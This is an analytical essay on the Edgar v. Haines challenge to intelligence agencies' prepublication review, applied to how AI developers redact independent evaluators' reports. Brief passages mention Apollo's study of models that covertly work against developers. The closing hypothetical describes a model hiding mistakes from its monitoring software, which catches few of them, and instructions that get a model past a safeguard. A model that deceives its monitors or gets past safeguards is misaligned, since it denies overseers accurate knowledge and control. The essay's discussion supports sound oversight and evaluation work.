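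Hazel thought that *Snepp* controlled the case, because its third footnote had called Snepp's agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting secrets. The agencies therefore had to show only that their rules were reasonable, which Hazel described as a "low threshold". The plaintiffs had argued mostly from the stricter requirements for film censors and parade permits, which he held were irrelevant under *Snepp*.

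The plaintiffs also argued that *Snepp* should apply only to people who, like Snepp, had known some of the government's most sensitive secrets. Hazel found no sign that the justices had meant to limit it that way. They had quoted Snepp's agreements in full, so they knew he had promised to submit unclassified writing too. The argument that a footnote written without full briefing deserved little weight also failed, because a trial judge has no power to discard a Supreme Court precedent on such grounds.

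Hazel wrote that the allegations about the system's breadth and inadequacies "do not appear inaccurate or implausible", and suggested that the plaintiffs take them to Congress or the agencies.

The plaintiffs had pointed out that the Fourth Circuit called review a prior restraint in Marchetti's case in 1972. Hazel thought it "at best doubtful" that the reasoning of that ruling had survived *Snepp*. His remark could hurt future authors, because the 1972 ruling is also the source of the CIA's duty to answer within 30 days, the closest thing authors have to a deadline that a court will enforce. Niemeyer did not mention the 30-day rule when he dealt with deadlines on appeal.

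### The Fourth Circuit's funnel

Niemeyer began with the agreements. None of the plaintiffs claimed that anyone had forced them to sign, or that the agreements were invalid as contracts. He held that by signing, they had knowingly waived their right to challenge the requirement to submit their writing for review and its stated conditions. "For the most part, that could end the matter," he wrote, but he went on to consider whether the rules were clear, how broad they were and how the agencies carried them out.

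He compared review to a funnel. A broad range of writing that might contain secrets enters at the top, and reviewers select only a narrow range for redaction at the bottom. The comparison is useful because authors must submit much more than reviewers may redact, and an author who confuses the two will think the system harsher than it is. But it leaves out the delay, since even an op-ed with no secrets in it has to wait for review.

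Niemeyer largely answered the complaint that authors must submit too much writing by distinguishing what agencies review from what they cut. Review is meant to catch secrets that authors reveal by accident, so agencies must see texts that merely might contain them. This is right as far as it goes, and the plaintiffs did not dispute that agencies need to read more than they cut, but they did dispute how much more. Niemeyer did not explain why ODNI needs to see everything its former staff write about "national security", or address whether a narrower rule would catch nearly as many secrets.

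On the number of people covered, he gave the example of a junior employee without a clearance who happens to learn something that could expose a secret, and whose writing would therefore be as dangerous as a cleared colleague's. He added that the definition of the material limits the burden on such people, since they need to submit only writing on the listed subjects. But he had just accepted that the definition covers "a broad range of materials", so it cannot limit the burden much. His example is also hard to reconcile with his point about waiver, because an employee who never had a clearance may never have signed an agreement. To restrict her writing, the government would have to rely on the Supreme Court's remark in *Snepp* that reasonable restrictions are allowed even without an agreement.

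The plaintiffs' third complaint was that reviewers could cut almost anything. Niemeyer replied that all four agencies look for classified information, information that could lead to it, or information that the law otherwise restricts. He accepted the usual argument that a former official can confirm facts already in the newspapers, and applied it even to events after the author left government. The plaintiffs did not dispute that agencies may prevent this, but objected that reviewers could go much further. The Knight First Amendment Institute overstated the problem when it wrote that ODNI's policy contained no review criteria. Hazel had found a commitment in it to protect "sensitive intelligence information", and ODNI's nondisclosure agreement describes review as a search for information that is classified or awaiting a decision on classification.

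The opinion is least convincing on deadlines. Niemeyer recognized that a slow process can delay speech until it interests only historians. But all four agencies had target times, and he thought complaints about a few books were not enough to strike down the rules as a whole. He expressly left open whether those reviews had taken too long.

The plaintiffs had alleged more than a few slow reviews. They had cited the CIA inspector general's forecast for new books, and judges are supposed to accept such facts at this stage of a case. The targets are also so loose that an author can hardly prove an agency violated one. ODNI, for example, promised an answer within 30 days "as priorities and resources allow".

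### Clear rules and broad rules

Both courts rejected the Fifth Amendment vagueness claim for similar reasons. Hazel thought that the plaintiffs understood the rules well enough and mainly disliked how much they covered. He added that authors can ask the review office when they are unsure, and that courts expect intelligence professionals to understand language about secrets better than most people. Niemeyer wrote that the plaintiffs' argument "misses the forest for the trees". He reasoned that a phrase like "pertains to" may be vague on its own, but the rules apply it to identifiable subjects, such as military matters, and a few close cases do not make a rule unconstitutionally vague.

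He also found most of the standards for cutting text to be binary, reasoning that information is either classified or not, and has either "been approved for public release" or not. The second standard is circular. When an NSA mathematician submits a memoir, the reviewer has to decide whether to approve it for release, so a rule to cut whatever has not been approved gives the reviewer no guidance.

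A clear rule can also have little to do with secrets. Hazel counted the NSA policy's check against "corporate messaging standards" among the specific instructions that kept reviewers from acting arbitrarily. The NSA's 2021 policy applies that check to official writing, where it makes more sense. But his reasoning shows why the vagueness claim could never have helped authors much, since an agency could defeat it with a precise rule against anything that departs from the agency's message.

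The plaintiffs' best evidence of confusion came from the government's own lawyers. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022), the government told the Supreme Court that the Defense Department's rule on "subjects of significant concern" applies only to current personnel. The Defense Department's public FAQ applied the rule to former employees, and so did Niemeyer, who used it as his example of a rule that employees of ordinary intelligence could follow. Hazel had noticed the same dispute and declined to settle it. A retired sergeant deciding whether to submit an article on veterans' housing would therefore find one answer on the Defense Department's website and another in the government's brief.

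### How much a signature gives up

The waiver argument is appealing because nobody has to work for the CIA, and people who accept access to secrets on certain terms should normally keep to them. As the Department of Justice pointed out, the Supreme Court wrote in 1995 that people who voluntarily take on a duty of confidentiality get less protection against limits on disclosure than unwilling members of the public.

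Most of the rules at issue, however, are not in the agreements. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that the agreements barely describe how review works and that the agencies set the details in policies they keep changing. Goodman signed his secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA in 1966, but the regulation the court examined dates from 2011. It is hard to see how he could have knowingly agreed to its conditions when he signed.

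The lawsuit shows how often the conditions change. In April 2022, ten months after the decision, the government notified the Fourth Circuit that the NSA had replaced the policy Niemeyer had relied on. The court's version of the CIA regulation was also out of date, though the government called the later changes minor.

The government also accepted that the agreements, even after they are signed, remain subject to the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which bars the state from offering a job on terms that improperly take away free speech. The CIA could not, for example, make its officers promise never to criticize a president. So a court still has to decide whether the condition is fair, and the answer depends on how strictly the court reviews it.

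Readers and publishers did not sign the agreements that require review. The Media Institute (2021) joined the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in a brief arguing that review restrains publishers as well as authors. A publisher can usually print what it has, but it cannot print a chapter that the author may not hand over. Niemeyer mentioned the public's interest in hearing from former officials only briefly, near the end of his opinion, writing that national security must "require some give in the plaintiffs' speech interests".

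### Three possible tests

The parties disagreed most about how strictly a judge should review the rules. The plaintiffs proposed two alternatives to the test the courts used.

| Test | Main Supreme Court cases | What the rules would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | *Snepp* (1980) | To be a reasonable way of protecting national security secrets |
| Broad limits on employees' speech | *National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) | To reduce real harms directly, with a benefit that outweighs the interests of all the affected speakers and their audiences |
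| Licensing of speech | *Freedman* (1965) and *Shuttlesworth* (1969) | To give officials narrow, objective and definite standards, and to include safeguards such as prompt decisions |

The middle test comes from a case about a law that barred federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The Supreme Court ruled against the ban, reasoning that a rule silencing a large group in advance does more damage than punishing one employee for one statement, so the government needs a better justification.

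The Knight Institute gave the example of a former ODNI employee who had narrow access to secrets about China's cyber capabilities decades ago and now writes an op-ed arguing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens democracy. It used this example because ODNI's rule plainly covers the op-ed. The rule passes a reasonableness test, since a person with access to secrets might accidentally reveal one in any article on national security. Under the 1995 test, the government would have to show that articles like hers have caused actual harm, or are likely to, and that reviewing them helps, which it would probably struggle to do. Under the licensing test, "national security" is almost certainly too loose a standard, and the Knight Institute argued that the lack of binding deadlines would invalidate any other licensing scheme.

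The government argued that the Supreme Court had already settled the question. It pointed out that Snepp had made nearly the same arguments in his 1979 petition. He had called the agreements that bound him and "thousands of other government employees" a classic system of prior restraint. He had also cited *Shuttlesworth* for the need for narrow and definite standards, and argued that the CIA could not make him give up his rights as a condition of employment. The Court rejected these arguments in its footnote. The Department of Justice added that the justices had cited *Snepp* in the 1995 case as an example of a permissible limit on employees' speech, which they would be unlikely to do if they were overruling it.

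Goldsmith and Hathaway supported the plaintiffs in the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court. Writing in Just Security, they called *Snepp* "an illegitimate foundation for today's prior restraint system". Their first reason was that the Court had decided the basic First Amendment question in a brief footnote. They wanted the Court to take a new case and either overrule *Snepp* or tell lower courts that it does not excuse the present system from serious scrutiny.

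The government is probably right that the justices meant the footnote to answer Snepp's objections, but it is much less clear that they meant it to answer everyone else's. The case before them involved one CIA officer with frequent access to secrets. They had no reason to think about a reservist's memoir, a manuscript passed among four agencies or a review that takes a year. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, the CIA and the NSA were then the only intelligence agencies that required former employees to submit their writing. A court can accept that requiring review is constitutional without accepting every rule an agency later adopts to carry it out.

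Niemeyer could have drawn that line without disobeying *Snepp*. He cited the 1995 case and its demanding standard, but then asked only whether the rules were "a reasonable and effective means" of protecting secrets. Applying the 1995 standard in full would probably have preserved review for a CIA officer's account of an operation. It would have made the system's broadest requirements harder to defend, such as ODNI's rule on national security and the Defense Department's coverage of people who never saw classified information. The result is also odd because current employees, whose speech can disrupt the office they work in, can invoke the stricter test against a broad ban, while people who left government years ago can only argue that the rules are unreasonable.

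The *Freedman* licensing test is harder to apply to prepublication review. If an agency had to go to court over every disputed passage in a memoir, as a film censor must over a disputed film, it would be litigating constantly over material it could not discuss in public. The test's requirement of a prompt decision would be much easier to apply, since an agency can answer on time without revealing anything.

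### The Supreme Court's refusal

In November 2021, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Reporters Committee with nine media organizations, a group of former national security officials, and Goldsmith and Hathaway filed friend-of-the-court briefs. Certpool's copy of the court's docket, *Timothy H. Edgar, et al. v. Avril D. Haines*, shows that the government obtained three extensions and answered in April 2022, nearly four months after its original deadline.

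The Department of Justice defended *Snepp* and argued that this was a poor case for reconsidering it. It again disputed the plaintiffs' standing, since the Supreme Court usually requires a future injury to be "certainly impending" and is especially strict in national security cases. It noted that Bhagwati had never submitted anything for review and did not plan to. The government also argued that the justices could not judge complaints about old redactions without examining the redactions, and that they should wait for ODNI to finish reviewing the agencies' policies. The plaintiffs replied that Congress had asked for a new policy five years earlier and that the government still could not say when it would be ready.

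The point about missing facts has some merit, because the justices would have had to judge four agencies' rules without a trial record or knowing whether any of the disputed cuts was justified. But the plaintiffs lacked a record partly because the government had persuaded Hazel to dismiss the case before they could build one.

On May 23, 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Because the refusal was not a ruling on the merits, it did not endorse Niemeyer's reasoning or reaffirm *Snepp*, and the Court can still take up the question in another case.

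The refusal still matters in practice because it left the Fourth Circuit's decision in force. That decision binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and all four agencies have their headquarters in Maryland or Virginia. The plaintiffs sued in Maryland on the basis that Goodman lived there. Someone living outside those states could probably sue closer to home and ask a different appeals court to disagree with the Fourth Circuit, but *Snepp* would bind that court too.

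Authors can still challenge what an agency does to a particular text. The government told the justices that someone who thinks a review has taken too long may sue to speed it up. That helps little, because the agency can end the suit by giving its decision, as happened to Danny Stillman. A suit over the duty to submit might go further. If a veteran who never had access to SCI asked a judge to declare that she need not submit a memoir about sexual harassment in her unit, the government would have to explain what secret it expected to find there, and could not defend the rule by pointing to CIA officers' memoirs.

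No later suit against the intelligence agencies' review rules as a whole seems to have reached an appeals court, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Directive 711 is constitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the plaintiffs, now represents the National Association of Immigration Judges in a related dispute over a restraint on its members' speech. The Institute's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) shows that the government asked the Supreme Court to review that case too. In April, NAIJ (2026) asked the justices to decide whether federal employees may challenge a prior restraint in court before anyone enforces it against them, or must first use the civil service's internal complaint system. The answer would matter mostly to people still in government. An NSA analyst who wanted to contest the rules before retiring might have to take her free-speech claim through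 a personnel process first, while a colleague who had already left could probably go straight to court.

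## What the record implies for review of AI evaluators' papers

AI developers also review outsiders' writing before publication. Evaluators are people or organizations outside a developer that test its models and report the findings. Some now work in the developer's offices, study models and documents that the public cannot see, and show the developer their report before releasing it. No developer or evaluator seems to have based its review terms on the government's prepublication review, so any lesson from the government's record is an inference. Some of these inferences are much better supported than others.

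### What developers and evaluators have agreed

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access close to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The lack of a veto made the headline of Boero's (2026) article for French readers about the arrangement, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

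Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to write under older terms, covering part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

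In November, Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions covered most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company told them it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

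Giving up a veto therefore does not guarantee that readers will see more. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November work drew on much other private data. When evaluators see more confidential material, a developer may want to cut more from what they write.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these groups publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

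Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will have access to at least one such model. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

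Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This resembles the government's rule on official acknowledgment, since a fact becomes usable when the institution confirms it. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the pilot.

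Governments have their own testing bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, but these bodies' agreements with developers about publication do not appear to be public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, but it is only advice. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Most of these terms can therefore still be negotiated.

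### What a developer can enforce and what a government can

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies. When Anthropic removes a paragraph from a METR report, METR cannot ask a judge to demand the "reasoned and detailed" explanation that *McGehee* requires of the CIA. Both Anthropic's power and METR's protection come mainly from the contract METR signed. An evaluator can therefore have fewer rights against a developer than a retired CIA officer has against the agency. Under *McGehee*, the government may not censor unclassified material by contract, but a developer's contract can cover everything non-public.

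Evaluators have some bargaining power because they can refuse bad terms or make them public. An evaluator who tests a released model through an ordinary account usually has not agreed to show anyone her paper before publication, though the account's terms of use may restrict some tests.

No court seems to have decided what a developer could win from an evaluator who skipped review but revealed nothing confidential. The *Snepp* majority rejected Justice Stevens's comparison with promises not to compete because the law on those promises concerns business competition. A developer guarding its lead over rivals is a business competitor, so Stevens's dissent may be a better guide to its contract than the majority opinion.

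How far *Snepp* lets a government review an evaluator's writing depends on what the evaluator signed and saw. If CAISI gave an outside biologist a security clearance to test a model against classified knowledge of weapons, she would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and *Snepp* would probably govern any duty to submit her writing. Her position would be less certain if she had signed an agreement with CAISI but had seen only a company's trade secrets. Judges might hold her to her promise, as they did the plaintiffs in *Edgar*. But *Snepp* rested on the need to protect national security, and *McGehee* would help her if the government tried to cut unclassified facts. *McGehee* did not involve company secrets held by the government, though, so she could not count on winning.

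*Snepp* gives the government little support for restricting an evaluator who has neither signed an agreement nor had access to state secrets. The majority's remark about restricting speech without an agreement concerned the CIA's own employees. If the government required anyone who found that a public model could help make a pathogen to get approval before publishing, the Pentagon Papers case and *Freedman* would be much closer precedents. Under them, the government would probably have to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case. A judge might still block publication of a working recipe for a weapon, but a general duty to submit papers on dangerous capabilities would be hard to defend.

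A government might also try to get around these limits by ordering a developer to use its contract to censor an evaluator. The evaluator could then argue that the government was the real censor and that the First Amendment therefore applied. None of this applies directly to the UK institute, which works under British law.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Timothy Edgar accepted the cuts to his book to avoid delay and to stay on good terms with the reviewers, who would be reading his later work.

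METR described a similar pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this, which few government memoirists have done.

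A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This became less true in the fall, after Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to let evaluators in. However, a company that needs an evaluator can still replace one that argued about redactions.

An evaluator is more exposed than Edgar was, because a developer can end the relationship or restrict the evaluator's access next time. ODNI could delay Edgar's next book but could not take back what he already knew. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI's four assessors had narrower access than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, only two seemed able to talk to employees, and none could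 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

Developers can control a paper before the redaction stage by limiting evaluators' access, which leaves no black bars for readers to notice. If evaluators won very strict limits on redaction, developers might respond by showing them less. Transluce's promise to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined is therefore as important as its right to describe the effect of redactions.

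It would also help if evaluators did not have to start every dispute. A contract could require that each contested redaction go to a third party automatically, and guarantee a second round of access before anyone knows what the first report will conclude. The evidence for these measures is modest. Edgar, METR and Melvin Goodman, who left out material on the CIA's director to avoid trouble, all described pressure to hold back, but nobody has measured how much writing it suppresses.

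### What evaluators should submit and what developers may cut

The government record strongly supports making the duty to submit depend on where information came from rather than on the subject of the paper. The CIA and ODNI define the duty largely by subject, so their reviewers receive huge numbers of harmless texts while authors wait. A developer can draw a narrower line because it knows which models, documents and staff it made available. An evaluator would submit anything that drew on them, but could write an op-ed on AI regulation or test a released model without asking. Even under this rule, an evaluator, like a former officer, may not always remember which of her ideas came from confidential material.

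The duty should also expire. Some government secrets outlast even the ten-year limit that the Knight Institute proposed, but details of a training run probably lose most of their commercial value once rivals have built better models. One or two years might therefore be enough, though a method of attack needs protection for as long as it works. This argument rests mostly on how quickly AI changes, and the government record adds little to it.

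Transluce's agreement with OpenAI goes beyond review by barring publication of any findings about internal-only models. This ban is easy to apply and protects the company's plans, but a developer's most capable models may be among those it has not released. The CIA imposed a similarly broad ban when it refused to let Valerie Wilson mention any service before 2002. Sending the findings to OpenAI's safety committee is a safeguard, but it does not inform the public.

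The developer should have to choose its grounds for redacting parts of a paper from a short list. Reasonable grounds include information that would help an attacker, information that would give a competitor a real advantage, and private details about individuals. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's November reports, which is a much broader ground because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. It resembles the Defense Department's power to cut unclassified facts that could pose a risk.

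The ban on cutting a finding "simply because" it is unfavorable is worth having, as is the Justice Department's similar rule. But it will rarely settle a dispute, because an embarrassing number can also be confidential. The CIA may cut only classified information, yet it has faced many complaints about unnecessary cuts. A short list of grounds for cuts would therefore help mainly if the developer also had to explain how it applied them. The evidence for the list on its own is only moderate.

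Cuts to an evaluation can do more damage than cuts to a memoir. A reader can follow a spy's story with a city's name blacked out, but cannot check a risk estimate without the figures behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so readers have no agreed test to use when figures are missing.

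*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but without the central estimate it gave a different impression from the private figures. Readers learned this because METR had seen both versions and could publish the comparison.

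### Reviewers, deadlines and reasons

The people best able to spot a dangerous detail usually work for the developer, and they may own shares in it. A developer could copy the rules in Directive 711 that limit experts to the pages they need and bar other uses of the draft. This would keep its press office from using the draft to prepare a rebuttal while the evaluator waits for an answer.

The final decision should rest with someone who has no part in selling the model or defending the company in public. The dispute over John Bolton's memoir, in which a political appointee reopened a career reviewer's finding, is the best evidence for this. The evidence is moderate because it is one case and the appointee may have been right about some passages.

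METR has already found a better way to handle referral than the government's. For its pilot, it wrote a separate private report for each of the four developers, and each decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the developers had no right to approve, and sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication. This avoided the single combined reply that Directive 711 requires. The drawback was that any company could have withdrawn before it approved the use of its information, and the public would not have known.

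The government record supports firm deadlines most clearly, because soft targets did not prevent very long waits. A developer that could hold a paper indefinitely would have as little reason to hurry as an agency does. AI results also lose their value faster than most memoirs do. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, less than half the 90 days that Directive 711 allows for reviewing a book. METR's judgment on Anthropic's mid-July models came out on November 5, nearly four months later, though there is no sign that review caused most of that gap.

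A binding deadline of perhaps two weeks would suit most papers. Passages that could help attackers need separate treatment, and developers already have rules for a similar problem, the disclosure of security flaws. OpenAI asks people who report flaws in its systems not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it does not commit to strict publication timelines, and in certain circumstances it may disclose a flaw without the vendor's consent. An evaluator could reasonably ask for some of the same freedom when a developer is slow to fix a problem.

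Developers should privately give the evaluator a reason for every cut. As at the CIA, an explanation may occasionally reveal a secret the evaluator didn't know, such as an unannounced product. But developers can usually tell an evaluator who has seen the confidential material and promised to protect it why a passage is sensitive. The government record strongly supports giving reasons, because it shows how little an author can do against unexplained cuts.

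AI evaluators are ahead of the government on public explanations. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions, including whether their scope and stated justification were reasonable. No outsider routinely does this for CIA memoirs. But METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. In the earlier pilot, it explicitly noted only the cuts it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers did not learn of the others.

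### Appeals and penalties

An appeal should go to someone outside the company who can read the disputed passage. After Anthony Shaffer and Mark Esper sued, the Defense Department released far more of their text than any judge ordered it to. The department had by then declassified some of the passages, and people who sue may have unusually strong cases. Still, the pattern suggests fairly strongly that reviewers reconsider when they expect an outsider to check their work.

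Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee without going through the company's executives, which makes this route more independent than an appeal inside the NSA. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an arbitrator chosen in advance by both sides would be better placed to rule against the company. The developer should also have to bring the case, since a nonprofit may lack the money or time to challenge one of the world's richest companies. A ruling within a week or two would matter more than an elaborate hearing.

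The *Snepp* penalty, loss of royalties, would achieve little here because evaluators mostly give their papers away. Losing access would matter more to them. A developer should be able to revoke access if an evaluator reveals confidential information or deliberately avoids review, but not if the evaluator reaches an unfavorable conclusion. An evaluator who skips review without disclosing anything confidential has still broken a promise, but a warning or a short suspension would probably be enough. These suggestions are the least certain because the government record has no good measure of which penalties deter people.

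The record more clearly supports protecting an evaluator who complies. A developer that clears a paragraph and later regrets it should not be able to sue over that paragraph or end the evaluator's access because of it. Directive 711 makes a similar promise to authors.

### An invented paper under two systems

Suppose a nonprofit spends six weeks at an AI developer and writes a paper on an unreleased model that sometimes hides its mistakes from the software monitoring it. The developer objects to four passages:

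- the amount of computing power used in the training run where the behavior appeared
- a series of instructions that gets the model past a safeguard
- a finding that the company's monitoring software missed 31 of 40 hidden mistakes
- a statement that staff have used the model since January, which a newspaper has already reported from an unnamed source

The evaluators tried the instructions only on the unreleased model, and they assume the developer will fix the safeguard before release. The developer's security team knows the same instructions also work on a product with millions of users.

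Under the first system, the developer aims to answer within 30 days, may cut anything non-public and does not have to give reasons. Under the second, the paper counts as cleared if the developer has not answered by day 30. In both, the security team is busy with an unrelated incident and does not read the paper until day 80.

| Disputed passage | Soft 30-day target | Deemed approval on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
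| Computing power | Cut; the evaluators do not contest it | Published; rivals learn a trade secret |
| Instructions for passing the safeguard | Cut; users stay protected | Published; attackers can use them on the released product |
| 31 of 40 mistakes missed | Cut, then replaced on day 110 by "a substantial share" | Published in full |
| Use of the model since January | Cut; the evaluators do not contest it | Published |

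With the soft target, the paper appears almost four months after the evaluators finished it. Only one of the four cuts clearly protects the public, but the evaluators contest only the cut to the finding about the monitoring software, because they hope to return in the fall and do not want to argue about everything. Readers learn that there was a problem but not how bad it was, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. The evaluators can state that redactions weakened the paper.

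Deemed approval gets the two most useful facts to readers by day 30, but it also releases the dangerous instructions. Careful evaluators might have withheld those themselves had they known about the other product. The loss of the trade secret matters to future evaluators as well as shareholders, because evaluators' access mostly depends on the developer's permission. After losing a trade secret because one team was busy, the developer might refuse to show the next group how it trains its models.

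The developer might also avoid deemed approval by objecting to everything on day 29. The evaluators would get an answer sooner than under the soft target, but they would lose all four passages until an appeal. Requiring reasons and an outside arbitrator would discourage this tactic, because the developer would have to defend each cut.

Under a better rule, the developer would have five working days to search the paper for anything that could help an attacker. Any passage it flagged would stay out until the developer fixed the problem or an arbitrator decided that publication was safe. The rest of the paper would count as cleared after two weeks unless the developer gave a specific reason for a cut and sent the dispute to the arbitrator. In this case, the evaluators could probably publish the finding about the monitor and the date when staff started using the model. The developer could probably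 keep its computing figure secret, though it might agree to give a broad range.

Five days would be enough only if the developer had someone ready to read the paper. The developer would know weeks in advance when the evaluators were due to finish, whereas the CIA usually cannot predict when a retired officer will submit a memoir. A developer might still label too many passages as dangerous, since that label would get it more time, so the arbitrator would have to understand attacks on AI systems. There may be few people who understand them and who neither work for a developer nor depend on one for access.
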